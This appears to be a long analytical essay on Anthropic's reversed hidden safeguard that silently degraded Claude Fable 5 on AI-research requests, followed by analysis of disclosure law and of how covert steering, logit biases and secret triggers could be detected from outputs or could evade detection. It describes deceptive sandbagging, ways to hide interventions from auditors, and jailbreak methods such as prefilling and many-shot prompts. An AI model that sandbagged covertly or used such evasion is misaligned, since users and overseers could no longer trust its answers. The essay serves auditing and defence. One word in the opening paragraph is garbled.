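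Prompt modification changes the text the model reads, for example by adding an instruction the user cannot see. A steering vector pushes the model's activations in a fixed direction while it runs. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra numbers that are used alongside the frozen weights. In its most common form, the software adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one, so 65,536 trained numbers can adjust a matrix of 16.8 million. The extra numbers can be stored in a separate file and applied only to flagged requests. All three methods leave the main we権file unchanged, though an inspector with access to the company's machines could find the separate file.

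Anthropic estimated that the interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could therefore have been affected far more often than the average customer. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent 0.1% of all requests, the safeguards would have altered 30% of the responses they received. If they were heavy users who sent 1% of all requests, the share would be 3%. An outsider who sent ordinary questions would hardly ever have triggered the safeguards.

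### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

Anthropic gave separate reasons for limiting this work and for doing so in secret. Its reasons for the limits came from its February 2026 Risk Report, in which it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and Anthropic argued that software could enforce this rule against those most willing to break it.

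Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguards only when it apologized. In a statement to developers that thezvi reproduces, the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one could be narrower, which let the company ship quickly "with very few false positives". thezvi explains that if users see a notice each time the classifier fires, they can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. The company must then widen the classifier to catch the rewordings, and the wider classifier blocks more innocent work. One user was already claiming, probably in jest, that Fable would help with research on model internals if he wrote "for safety reasons" every few words and never used the word "improve".

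The argument for secrecy is serious, and it also applies to fraud and spam filters. But secrecy removes the means of correcting mistakes. A student whose coursework set off the original safeguard would have received a poorer answer and had no reason to complain, so Anthropic could not have learned from users how often this happened. Its claim of very few false positives rested on its own testing.

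Secrecy would also have worked less well against the intended targets than against ordinary users. A laboratory that builds training systems measures how fast they run and can compare several models on the same task, which a student usually cannot do. And since Anthropic disclosed on the day of the launch that the safeguard existed, a competent rival knew from the start to check for it.

### Objections and reversal

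The passage was on page 13 of the card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, and readers found it within hours. Willison credits a reader named Jonathon Ready with pointing it out, and believes it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

Some critics objected to the secrecy itself. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is misaligned by definition. He could accept an open refusal, and asked why Anthropic had not simply used a classifier to move AI research requests to a weaker model, as it did for biology. He also suspected a commercial motive, because Anthropic hid its restrictions only on the subject on which it competes. The timing also left the restriction open to that reading, since the launch came just over a week after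 Anthropic had confidentially filed papers for a stock market listing (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

Others objected to the restriction itself, visible or not. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was allowing itself to use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, which would widen the imbalance of power between them. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, complained that the limits would weaken the AI side of cancer and Alzheimer's research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the episode strengthened the claim that companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Goldman also found experienced users, including Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, who praised the model and did not dwell on the restrictions.

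thezvi defends the restriction and condemns the secrecy. His argument turns on the cost of suspicion. A hidden safeguard that touches 0.03% of requests may seem cheaper than a visible one that touches ten times as many. But if people worry about 3% of their requests, and put every odd answer down to sabotage, the hidden version does more harm. Many people on social media were indeed confident that the true rate was far above 0.03%. They had no way to show it, and Anthropic had published nothing that would refute them. He adds a point against the critics. All AI companies train their models to avoid some content in ways users cannot see, so the dispute is over how much hidden inhibition is acceptable. The comparison has a limit, since a safeguard in the serving stack can single out particular customers.

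Goldman reported the reversal on 10 June, the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told her. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes a nearly identical statement to Wired. He welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. Lambert added a note to his post on 11 June saying that the change had met a key concern but did not fully restore trust.

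Anthropic issued a revised card the same day. The table compares the two versions of the safeguard.

| | At launch, 9 June | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| What answers a flagged request | Fable 5, made less effective | Opus 4.8 in the apps; by default nothing in the developers' interface |
| What the customer sees | An ordinary answer | A notice naming the model, or a refusal with its reason |
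| Expected errors | "Very few false positives" | More false positives while Anthropic refines the classifiers |
| How the customer can object | Would not know there was anything to object to | Feedback buttons and an appeal form |

Developers can also have flagged requests passed on automatically, and the returned data then records the switch. The revised safeguard still restricts the same kinds of work. Users can now see when it acts, but they are interrupted more often.

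### What the prototypes did to the model

The revised card keeps one piece of technical evidence about the abandoned method, in section 7.6 on model welfare, the question of whether an AI system has interests that its makers should respect. Anthropic reports there that the initial safeguards "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in running copies of the model. The company compares this behaviour to "answer thrashing", a pattern it had seen in an earlier model, in which the reasoning keeps switching back and forth between answers.

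Anthropic then tracked apparent distress through outward signs and through probes that read the model's activations. By these measures, the model showed no more distress with the launched version of the safeguards than without safeguards. The company also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic considered the central ones resolved before the launch. In later interviews, Mythos 5 preferred the open version that replaced the hidden one, though it still had reservations.

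Whatever one thinks of the distress, the reasoning failures suggest that degrading a model selectively is difficult. The laboratory studies showed that degrading a model is easy, but Anthropic was trying to make Fable 5 worse at one kind of work while leaving it otherwise normal, and its first attempts visibly disrupted the model's reasoning.

The fix for the distress also made the safeguard harder to detect, because customers might have noticed and reported looping, agitated reasoning. Anthropic had good reasons to remove this symptom, but a provider that wanted to keep an intervention secret would remove it too. The launched version suggests that a company can remove the most noticeable side effects of a runtime change before release. Other side effects may have remained, since the published measurements cover distress but not the quality of the answers.

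### What Anthropic has not published

The phrase "methods such as" leaves open which method Fable 5 used. It may have been a steering vector, a hidden instruction, a file of extra weights or some combination, and "runtime modification" in section 7.6 would fit any of them. The evidence shows that a leading company listed steering vectors among its methods for a hidden control and deployed a control fitting that description, but it doesn't establish that the company used steering in a commercial product.

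Anthropic has also not published how much it weakened the answers. It forecast, without giving a figure, that the interventions would have minimal effect on the model's behaviour apart from limiting its effectiveness at developing frontier models. A benchmark comparison like the one on Terminal-Bench would have measured the weakening by running the same weights on typical frontier-development tasks with the safeguard on and off. Anthropic has not named or notified the organisations whose requests were affected. thezvi reports that Anthropic described foreign adversaries as the main target, but the same description of topics could have covered a university group working on training methods.

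The revision removed some of the available evidence. According to the changelog, Anthropic deleted a footnote on the alignment properties of models running under the first safeguards because it considered the footnote no longer relevant. The changelog is a good record of what changed, but it doesn't include the deleted text.

The episode did not test whether customers would have noticed the safeguard on their own, because they learned of it on the day it began and Anthropic replaced it within days. No outsider found it by studying the model's answers, but there was little time to try. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic discusses the risk that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI companies. It judges that customers would be fairly likely to notice steps towards serious harm, from the model's visible reasoning or from "clumsy or inexplicable actions", but it considers this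 only a weak protection. A slightly worse design for a training system would not look clumsy or inexplicable, so customers could miss it.

In the same passage, Anthropic says that in its automated tests, its models tend to show a more positive view of Anthropic and its leaders than of other AI developers. The company calls this anecdotal and sees no sign that it amounts to a tendency to undermine anyone. It is still a small example of a bias towards the developer that did not come from a safeguard.

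### Claude's constitution and the rule against sandbagging

Anthropic trains Claude towards the values in a public document called Claude's constitution. One passage concerns sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. As Forethought quotes it, Claude should help users "to the best of its ability" or else "make any ways in which it is failing to do so clear", and should not be "deceptively sandbagging its response". This passage was meant to prevent quietly weakened answers like those from Fable 5.

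Whether Anthropic broke its own rule depends on whether the rule applies to the company or only to the model. Read narrowly, the clause covers the model's own conduct. A steering vector can make the model less capable without the model deciding anything, and a model that does its best with altered activations has not deceived anyone. On this reading, any deception was the company's. Prompt modification would be harder to excuse, because an added instruction to give weak help and keep quiet about it would ask the model to do exactly what the clause forbids. Anthropic has not revealed which method it used, so outsiders can't tell which case applies.

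Forethought takes the broader view, calling the safeguard plausibly "a system-level intervention that ran contrary to the training-time commitment". This seems the better reading for customers, who rely on the answer and cannot separate the model from the software around it. A promise about the model's honesty does little for them if the company may override it whenever a classifier fires.

Anthropic disclosed the safeguard publicly, but on page 13 of a document that few customers read, and it did not notify the people affected at the time. Mythos 5 produced a similar objection when Anthropic asked which parts of the constitution it endorsed least. Its answers included the argument that "honesty-to-the-system is not honesty-to-the-person", since most users have not read the company's published norms. A model's opinion is not evidence about ethics, but the distinction fits the safeguard well.

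### A pledge and a system spec

Several AI companies publish a model spec, a document like the constitution that describes how their models should behave, and outsiders have treated these specs as a check on hidden agendas. According to Forethought, the Fable episode showed that a company can leave its published spec unchanged and still make the service depart from it. Forethought considers undeclared changes at serving time far easier to hide than undeclared changes to training targets, and concludes that work on model specs, including the writer's own, matters less than it had seemed.

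The first is a company pledge not to degrade or alter answers through undisclosed interventions applied under certain conditions while the model runs. The company would also promise to display its disclosed interventions prominently. Employees who found a breach could then cite the public commitment when they reported it.

The prominence rule is essential because a ban on undisclosed interventions alone would have permitted Anthropic's safeguard, which the company had disclosed. The pledge covers only interventions that apply under certain conditions, so it would miss a company that added a bias of +0.5 to product A for every customer, every day. The word "alter" is also very broad. Taken literally, it would cover a copyright filter, a format restriction or a classifier that blocks instructions for making a weapon, so a workable pledge would need a list of permitted kinds of intervention.

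The second proposal would close part of that gap. A company could declare that its model spec applies equally to the model and to every deployment of it, or it could write a separate "system spec" describing how the whole service behaves. Under a system spec, a promise of impartial product advice would cover bias from training, a steering vector or the sampler, whether constant or conditional. Extending the constitution's clause on sandbagging in this way would clearly have ruled out Fable's hidden safeguard.

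Both proposals rely on trusting the company. Forethought concedes that they would give only rather weak protection, as model specs already do, and wants outside verification to follow. The proposals would mainly help by changing how a company works internally. Without a written rule, engineers asked to write a trigger may see it as ordinary product work. A public pledge would also give a company something to cite if a government pressed it to tilt answers.

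### Duties to disclose in law

The European Union's AI Act contains the two provisions that seem most relevant. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fable's safeguard fits poorly because it weakened technical help and did not try to influence anyone's decisions. A model that secretly favoured one accounting program would fit the first conditions better, but a firm that buys slightly inferior software has probably not suffered significant harm. Covertly biased advice about medical treatment would be more likely to meet all the conditions.

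Article 50's transparency rules require providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI system and to mark generated content so that software can recognise it. They also require notices about emotion recognition and deepfakes. On the article's wording, a chatbot that identifies itself as AI and marks its output can comply while a hidden control changes what it recommends. The article was also not due to apply until August 2026, after the Fable episode.

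Article 53 of the Act may be more relevant for businesses. It requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. An undisclosed limit on what the model will do well seems like information this documentation should include. But the duty concerns the model, and a regulator would have to decide whether it also covers software that the provider wraps around the model.

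Consumer law is older and more general. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices treats it as misleading to omit material information that consumers need for an informed purchase, or to hide a commercial purpose. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, and the Commission counts an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A company that charged customers for its best model and secretly served them a worse one could face claims under both laws. But the directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, which would exclude most people who build training systems. Anthropic could also point out that its system card had disclosed the practice.

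These rules are most relevant to the sponsored assistant that Camargo describes. The directive's banned practices include paid promotion disguised as editorial content in the media and undisclosed paid placement in search results. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as either. Laws written to protect buyers are much harder to apply when answers sell nothing and nobody paid for their tilt towards a political party or government.

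## What can be proved from outputs alone

Enforcing these laws requires evidence of what a provider did, but outsiders can usually collect only the service's answers. Several mathematical results show limits on what outsiders can infer from those answers, however many they collect. Some of these results apply much less broadly than their wording suggests.

### The same answers from different systems

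Suppose an auditor has worked out exactly how likely a service is to choose each next token in some context. Call these probabilities $Q(w)$, and let $P(w)$ be the probabilities that the advertised model would give. Camargo proves that some logit rule turns $P$ into $Q$, provided that $P$ gives at least some probability to every token that $Q$ does. (Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the condition nearly always holds.) The proof consists of writing the rule down. Let the score added to each logit be

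$$\lambda s(w) = \ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

Adding a score to a logit multiplies the token's probability by $e$ to the power of that score, so

$$P(w)\,e^{\lambda s(w)} = P(w)\cdot\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)} = Q(w)$$

The values of $Q$ already add up to one, so $Q$ needs no rescaling. If a second company's weights produce $Q$ directly and its serving stack adds nothing, the two services give every token the same probability, and no test of their outputs can tell them apart.

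In the accounting example, an auditor might find that a service recommends A 57.4% of the time, B 34.8% and the rest 7.7%, where the advertised model would give 45%, 45% and 10%. The formula gives scores of +0.244 for A and −0.256 for everything else. The gap is 0.5, which is the bias used earlier to produce these figures. But a company could also have trained its model to give exactly these percentages.

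Camargo therefore separates detection, which shows that a service differs from a reference model, from attribution, which locates the cause. The cause might be a different version of the weights, a hidden instruction, a retrieved document, a steering vector or the sampler. It can also change over time, since a company can alter its serving rules without changing the model's name. A customer who wants impartial advice needs only detection. Attribution matters to whoever has to fix the problem or answer for it, because retraining a model doesn't remove a bias from the sampler. If the model's developer and the company that serves it blame each other, they cannot settle the dispute from the outputs alone.

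### Simple rules leave a pattern

The proposition deals with one context at a time. To imitate another model through a whole conversation, Camargo's logit rule would need the right correction for every text that could come up. Those corrections depend on $Q$, so in general the provider would have to run the other model to calculate them. A provider with a more modest aim would prefer a rule that takes less compute, and such rules are restrictive enough to recognise from the outputs.

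A constant bias is the clearest case. If the provider adds $\delta$ to the logit of token $a$ and nothing to that of token $b$, the sum in the softmax formula cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

$$\ln\frac{P'(a)}{P'(b)} = (z_a + \delta) - z_b = \ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} + \delta$$

The left side is the log-odds of $a$ against $b$. The bias shifts it by exactly $\delta$ in every context, although the probabilities change by different amounts. The table shows this for a bias of +0.5 on A and three invented questions.

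| Question about | A and B, reference model | A and B, served model | Log-odds, reference | Log-odds, served | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small firm | 45.0%, 45.0% | 57.4%, 34.8% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A firm with foreign branches | 10.0%, 60.0% | 15.5%, 56.3% | −1.79 | −1.29 | 0.50 |
| A sole trader | 80.0%, 5.0% | 86.8%, 3.3% | 2.77 | 3.27 | 0.50 |

An auditor with log probabilities from the service and a reference model can find the bias by subtracting the reference log-odds from the served log-odds. A shift on one question is weak evidence of a bias, since any change to the model would produce some shift. The same shift across many questions is stronger evidence, because a retrained model would be unlikely to produce it. The method also works if the service changes the temperature. If the service adds a bias $\delta$ and then divides the logits by a temperature $T$, the served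 log-odds are $(\text{reference} + \delta)/T$. Plotted against the reference log-odds, they fall on a straight line with slope $1/T$, from which the auditor can recover both $T$ and $\delta$.

This shows what form the change takes but not where it was made. Some models have a constant for each token in their final layer, and raising A's constant by 0.5 in the weights would have the same effect as a logit bias. The finding would still be hard to explain innocently, because ordinary training is very unlikely to favour one company's name by the same amount in every sentence.

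A provider could hinder the test by withholding log probabilities or by reporting the values from before it applied the bias. In the second case, the auditor would have to compare the reported values with how often the service actually chose each token. The provider could also use a scorer that reacts to the text. The shift would then vary with context, and the auditor would find a difference but no simple rule behind it. Camargo suggests checking whether such differences cluster around particular companies, political topics, regions or accounts. Statistical tests determine how many answers these comparisons need.

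### Rare triggers

The subtraction works only if the bias is active when the auditor asks. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If each request has a probability $p$ of setting off an intervention, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent requests does so is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For a 95% chance, $n$ must be at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$, or about $3/p$ when $p$ is small. With $p = 0.0003$, the auditor needs 9,985 random requests. A thousand requests would give a 26% chance.

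A tester may also receive an altered answer without recognising it. Ten thousand random requests would produce about three altered answers. Suppose a screening program catches 90% of altered answers and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. It would raise about 100 false alarms and 2.7 correct ones, so fewer than 3% of its flags would be right. For at least half the flags to be right, the program could wrongly flag no more than about one ordinary answer in 3,700.

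Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, found the same obstacle in experiments. They studied ten kinds of covert influence, including commercial and political manipulation. They left two small open models unmodified and wrote software around them that produced the influence only on chosen topics, much as a serving stack could. To make detection easier, they had the models express each influence openly in a single answer. Classifiers trained on one set of topics still failed on others. For several kinds of influence, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell below 0.15. The classifiers also flagged harmless answers that shared vocabulary with manipulative ones. Using language models as judges did not solve the problem, and neither did larger or reasoning models. The detectors either overwhelmed auditors with false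 alarms or missed rare manipulations.

Averaging over many answers doesn't make a random search practical either. If the service applied a bias of +0.5 to a random 0.03% of accounting questions, detecting it by comparison with an unmodified model would take about 2.8 billion answers from each, versus about 250 if the bias were always on.

These figures change greatly if the auditor can choose requests that are likely to set off the trigger. A trigger fires on a subject or a kind of user, so its rate among requests on that subject or from those users can be hundreds of times higher than in all traffic. The middle rows of the table use the shares calculated earlier for organisations that Anthropic's safeguards might have affected most.

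| Source of the requests | Share that set off the trigger | Requests for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of all traffic | 0.03% | 9,985 |
| A heavy user whose work sometimes touches the subject | 3% | 99 |
| A user who works mostly on the subject | 30% | 9 |
| An account that the trigger excludes | 0% | No number is enough |

The auditor has to guess the subject, but the likely beneficiaries of a hidden loyalty are few enough to list. Sending 99 requests about each of 500 politicians, companies and governments would take about 50,000 requests, which is affordable. Even with the right subject, the test may miss the loyalty if the trigger also depends on something else. Srivastav and colleagues note that covert influence may appear only with certain phrasings or user profiles, and some triggers, like the one for Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguard, may need a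 long exchange.

Log probabilities are less useful for detecting a rule in the serving code than for detecting a bias in the weights. *Distill to Detect* (2026) studies models whose concealed preference shows in their text only when a prompt touches its subject. On other prompts, the preference still leaves a trace in the token probabilities. The method trains a small add-on, called a cartridge, to reproduce the difference between the suspected model and its original version, and the model with the add-on then expresses the preference openly. A rule in the serving code need not leave such a trace, because when its condition is not met, it adds nothing to the logits and the probabilities are exactly those of the unmodified model.

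### Undetectable watermarks

Cryptographers have proved that a provider can change how a model's words are chosen in a way that no outsider can feasibly detect. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, gave the definition that later work uses. It imagines a test $D$ that can query two systems. One is the original model, including its token probabilities. The other is either an ordinary service running that model or a service that adds a watermark using a secret key. The test can ask any questions, choosing each in the light of earlier answers, and it outputs 1 if it decides that the watermark is present. The watermark is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a feasible time,

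$$\left|\Pr[D = 1 \mid \text{ordinary}] - \Pr[D = 1 \mid \text{watermarked}]\right| \le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the level of security, and $\text{negl}(\lambda)$ shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in $\lambda$, so the test does almost no better than guessing.

In the simplest scheme, the software writes complete answers one after another and sends the first one for which a function with a secret key returns $b$ zeros. With $b = 10$, this takes about 1,024 drafts on average. Someone with the key can check a text by applying the function to it, and an unrelated text passes by chance only once in 1,024 times. To anyone without the key, the function's results look like coin tosses, so picking a draft by its result looks the same as picking one at random. This fails if the same draft occurs repeatedly, because the function always returns the same result for it,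 so the scheme assumes that every possible answer is extremely improbable.

The main scheme doesn't need that assumption or the wasted drafts. It lets the model write normally until the text contains enough randomness, measured as $-\log_2$ of the text's probability under the model, and then uses that text as a seed for later choices. An answer the model was almost certain to give carries no watermark, since any change to it would be detectable. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

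The guarantee is stronger than the non-distortion property of Google's SynthID-Text, which holds on average over all possible keys, whereas a working service uses a particular key. In the earlier one-round example, a key that favoured A would give it a probability of 69.8% every time the same four tokens came before it. An auditor could see this by repeating the question, unless the software guarded against repeated contexts. Christ and colleagues make the same point about an earlier proposal whose guarantee no longer held once two answers shared a long enough passage.

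A hidden loyalty cannot be undetectable in this sense, because its value depends on a measurable change in behaviour. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, explains that an undetectable scheme must preserve quality under any efficiently computable measure, because otherwise the measure itself could be used to detect the watermark. Similarly, if a service recommended A noticeably more often than the original model would, a program could soon tell the two apart by counting recommendations. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) uses undetectability as a strict standard of preserved quality.

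The argument shows that a revealing test exists, but the auditor still has to think of it, in this case counting accounting programs. It also doesn't rule out interventions that activate only on inputs nobody can find. A rule triggered by a secret string of 20 random letters could change the model's behaviour drastically, and no outsider would set it off by guessing. Such a trigger is useful to someone who knows the string, for example to get help that the model refuses to everyone else. Christ and colleagues cite earlier work that used cryptography to plant undetectable backdoors in neural networks. A provider that wanted to influence the public would need a trigger that ordinary users set off, and an auditor could look for it by copying their questions or, with permission, using their accounts.

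The proofs establish that a sampler can pass every outside test and still be modified. A provider could mark all its text with a secret signal that nobody without the key could detect. But *SoK* notes that no scheme can hide from a tester with unlimited computing power.

### Steering as a weight edit

The difficulty of attribution also applies to changes inside the model. As *Why Steering Works* showed, adding a constant vector to the output of a layer of the form $Wh + b$ is the same as changing $b$. Removing a direction, the usual way to suppress a behaviour such as refusal, can likewise be the same as changing $W$. Suiche, in *Shipping a Behaviour Change in 20 Kilobytes*, a practitioner's blog post about removing refusals from open models, sets out the algebra. To remove a direction $d$ of length 1 from an activation $h$, the software measures how far $h$ points along $d$ and subtracts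 that part:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d = (I - d\,d^{\mathsf T})\,h$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If $h$ is the output of a single matrix, $h = Wx$, then

$$h' = (I - d\,d^{\mathsf T})\,W x = W'x, \qquad W' = W - d\,(d^{\mathsf T} W)$$

Someone can calculate $W'$ once, save it in the weights file and never edit the activations again. The change to the matrix is the product of one column and one row, so 8,192 numbers are enough to describe how all 16.8 million entries change.

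Removing $d$ from the residual stream gives the same result as removing it from each layer's output, because the stream is the sum of those outputs. The weight edit must therefore cover every matrix that writes into the stream. Suiche compared 126 such edits with removal at run time in one open model, and both versions answered 81.2% of the test requests.

A second, more complicated model had no convenient equivalent edit. Each layer contained 256 alternative subnetworks, and a complete edit would have needed about 11,000 changes. The model also kept several parallel streams and merged them after each layer, so no single matrix produced the activations Suiche steered. Removing the direction from the merged stream left 3.8% of refusals, but removing it only from the attention output left 34%, because other parts of the model added it back. These measurements come from one practitioner, Suiche,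 who acknowledges defects in the scoring. The algebra is exact where its condition holds, but for many modern models steering would be far easier for a provider than the matching edit.

When the edit and the steering are equivalent, the model gives the same answers with either one, so an outsider who sees only the answers can't tell which the provider used.

### Internal states that no prompt produces

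Steering and prompting can look alike from outside, since either might make a model cheerful or evasive. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost never produces an internal activation that a prompt could also produce. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length can receive only finitely many prompts. Each prompt produces one activation at a given position, so prompts can reach only finitely many isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector moves the activation away from one of these points, and the chance of landing exactly on another is zero.

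Steering vectors are not random, however, because researchers calculate them from the model's own activations. Mishra and colleagues therefore define a function of the model's weights that measures the squared distance between the steered activation and the one produced by some other prompt:

$$g(\Theta) = \lVert F(s';\Theta) - F(s;\Theta) - v(\Theta)\rVert^2$$

Here $F(s;\Theta)$ is the activation that prompt $s$ produces with weights $\Theta$, and $v(\Theta)$ is the vector calculated by subtracting average activations. For models built from sufficiently smooth functions, a power series describes $g$ near every point. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues find weights for which $g$ is not zero, so a model that starts from random weights has probability zero of a match. The result also holds for trained models, and for vectors calculated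 from at least two examples of each kind. Even if someone chose a vector to force a match at one token, the activations would almost surely diverge at the next.

They also searched for prompts that would produce the steered activations in three open models with about half a billion to one billion parameters. The SipIt algorithm recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token at each position. It recovered every original prompt from unaltered activations, but failed at the first token on all the steered ones. When the researchers took the nearest tokens instead, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering. Putting 32 to 64 examples of harmful answers in the prompt often overcame the model's refusals, as steering did, but moved the activations further from the steered ones.

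An outside auditor cannot use this result directly, because it concerns activations and the auditor sees only the model's words. Quite different activations can lead to similar answers, as Mishra and colleagues showed by making models begin their replies with "Here". On Llama 3 8B, this raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 3.8% to 92.8%, while steering raised it to 99.0%. The theorem also rules out only exact matches, so a prompt might still produce activations close to the steered ones. It does not cover quantization, the rounding of a model's numbers to save memory, although an experiment with a heavily rounded model gave the same result.

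The theorem does matter for testing before release. A company that tests an unmodified model with many thousands of prompts never puts it into the states that steering would create, so finding no problems is weak evidence about the steered service. An inspector who can read activations has a much better chance of detecting steering than one who sees only text, because they can run the same prompt through the reference weights, compare the activations and look for a displacement that no prompt would explain. Whether the model itself can report such a displacement is a separate experimental question.

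### Many vectors with the same effect

Finding out that a provider steers its model would still not reveal which vector it uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors produce the same outputs. For a small push of strength $\alpha$, the logits change approximately in proportion:

$$o(\alpha) \approx o(0) + \alpha J v$$

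The matrix $J$ records how strongly each entry of the activation affects each logit. If $v_0$ is a direction that has no effect on any logit, then $J v_0 = 0$, and

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

So adding any multiple of $v_0$ to $v$ does not change its effect. For example, if the third entry of a three-entry activation affected no logit, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) would have the same effect.

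The algebra is correct, but it assumes that some direction has no effect on the outputs. A model with 4,096 entries in its activations and 128,256 logits has far more outputs than inputs, so every direction may have some effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that the effective rank of such matrices is often low, which means that many directions have little effect, but not that any have none. The matrix $J$ also changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. An auditor with precise log probabilities for many prompts could therefore narrow down the candidates much further than the proposition implies.

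Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments support a looser claim. They steered models with 3 and 8 billion parameters towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, then added random directions at right angles to each steering vector. On average, answers from the original and altered vectors differed by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. For sentiment, two ways of calculating the vector gave substantially different directions (cosine −0.54), but the answers differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two vectors that barely changed sentiment would also produce similar answers. In another test, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7, which they attributed to noisy classifiers.

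Luo and colleagues' work on sycophancy supports the practical point more strongly, because even vectors only loosely aligned with the original had most of its effect. An outsider who reconstructed a vector from a service's answers could show that it reproduces the behaviour, but not that the provider used it. A rule banning one particular vector would be just as weak, because the provider could switch to another with nearly the same effect.

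## Statistical tests of a model from outside

An auditor may be able to show that a model's answers have changed without knowing how the provider altered it. The auditor collects answers from an endpoint, the online address where a provider serves a model, and compares them with answers from a reference model or with the endpoint's own earlier answers. A statistical test then estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Researchers designed most of these tests to catch companies that secretly serve a cheaper model than the one they advertise, and have hardly tried them on steering or on a bias towards one company.

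### Counting recommendations

An auditor who suspects a particular bias can test for it by counting answers. In the accounting example, the reference model recommends A in 45% of its answers and the biased service does so in 57.4%. The auditor can run the reference model enough times to know its rate almost exactly, then put the same question to the service $n$ times. Even an unbiased service's share would vary around 45% by chance. The auditor therefore raises an alarm only if the share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 45%, which would happen 5% of the time with an unbiased service.

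The power of a test is the chance that it detects a difference that is really there. With $p_0$ for the reference rate and $p_1$ for the biased one, a power of 80% requires

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.975 + 0.416}{0.1243}\right)^2 \approx 125$$

In 125 answers, an unbiased service would recommend A about 56 times and the biased one about 72 times. The auditor would flag the service at 68 or more recommendations of A. Users who pooled their answers without a reference needed about 500 answers for the same statistical power, half of them from people the bias affected.

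Smaller biases take many more answers to detect, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. A bias of +0.1 would raise A's share to only 47.5%, and detecting it would take about 3,150 answers. Searching for an unknown beneficiary also takes more answers. An auditor who tested 500 possible beneficiaries at the 5% level would expect 25 false alarms if the service were honest. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at about 5%, the auditor would have to test each beneficiary at the 0.01% level, which takes about 360 answers per beneficiary, or 180,000 in total.

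A program could collect that many answers, but the count works only if the auditor asks the right question, the trigger fires and a reference exists. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their main commercial models, so outsiders can't run reference copies of them. For open models, researchers have developed general tests that don't require the auditor to guess which subject to ask about.

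### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the problem into a comparison of two piles of text, one from the endpoint and one from the reference model. Their best test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt contain the same token. If $k(y, y')$ is that count, the test estimates

$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[k(y_P, y_P')\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[k(y_Q, y_Q')\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[k(y_P, y_Q)\right]$$

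where $y_P$ and $y_P'$ are answers from the reference model and $y_Q$ and $y_Q'$ are answers from the endpoint. If both run the same model, answers from different piles agree as often as answers from the same pile, and $D$ is zero. In the accounting example, with answers one token long, two reference answers agree 41.5% of the time, two biased answers 45.7%, and one of each 42.3%, so $D$ is about 0.026. To learn how large $D$ can be by chance, the researchers compared the reference model with itself 1,000 times.

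The test used prompts that asked models to continue Wikipedia passages in five languages. With 25 prompts, about ten answers to each and at most 50 tokens per answer, it had a median power of 77.4% across a range of alterations, including two kinds of quantization (rounding) and a watermark that changes the logits.

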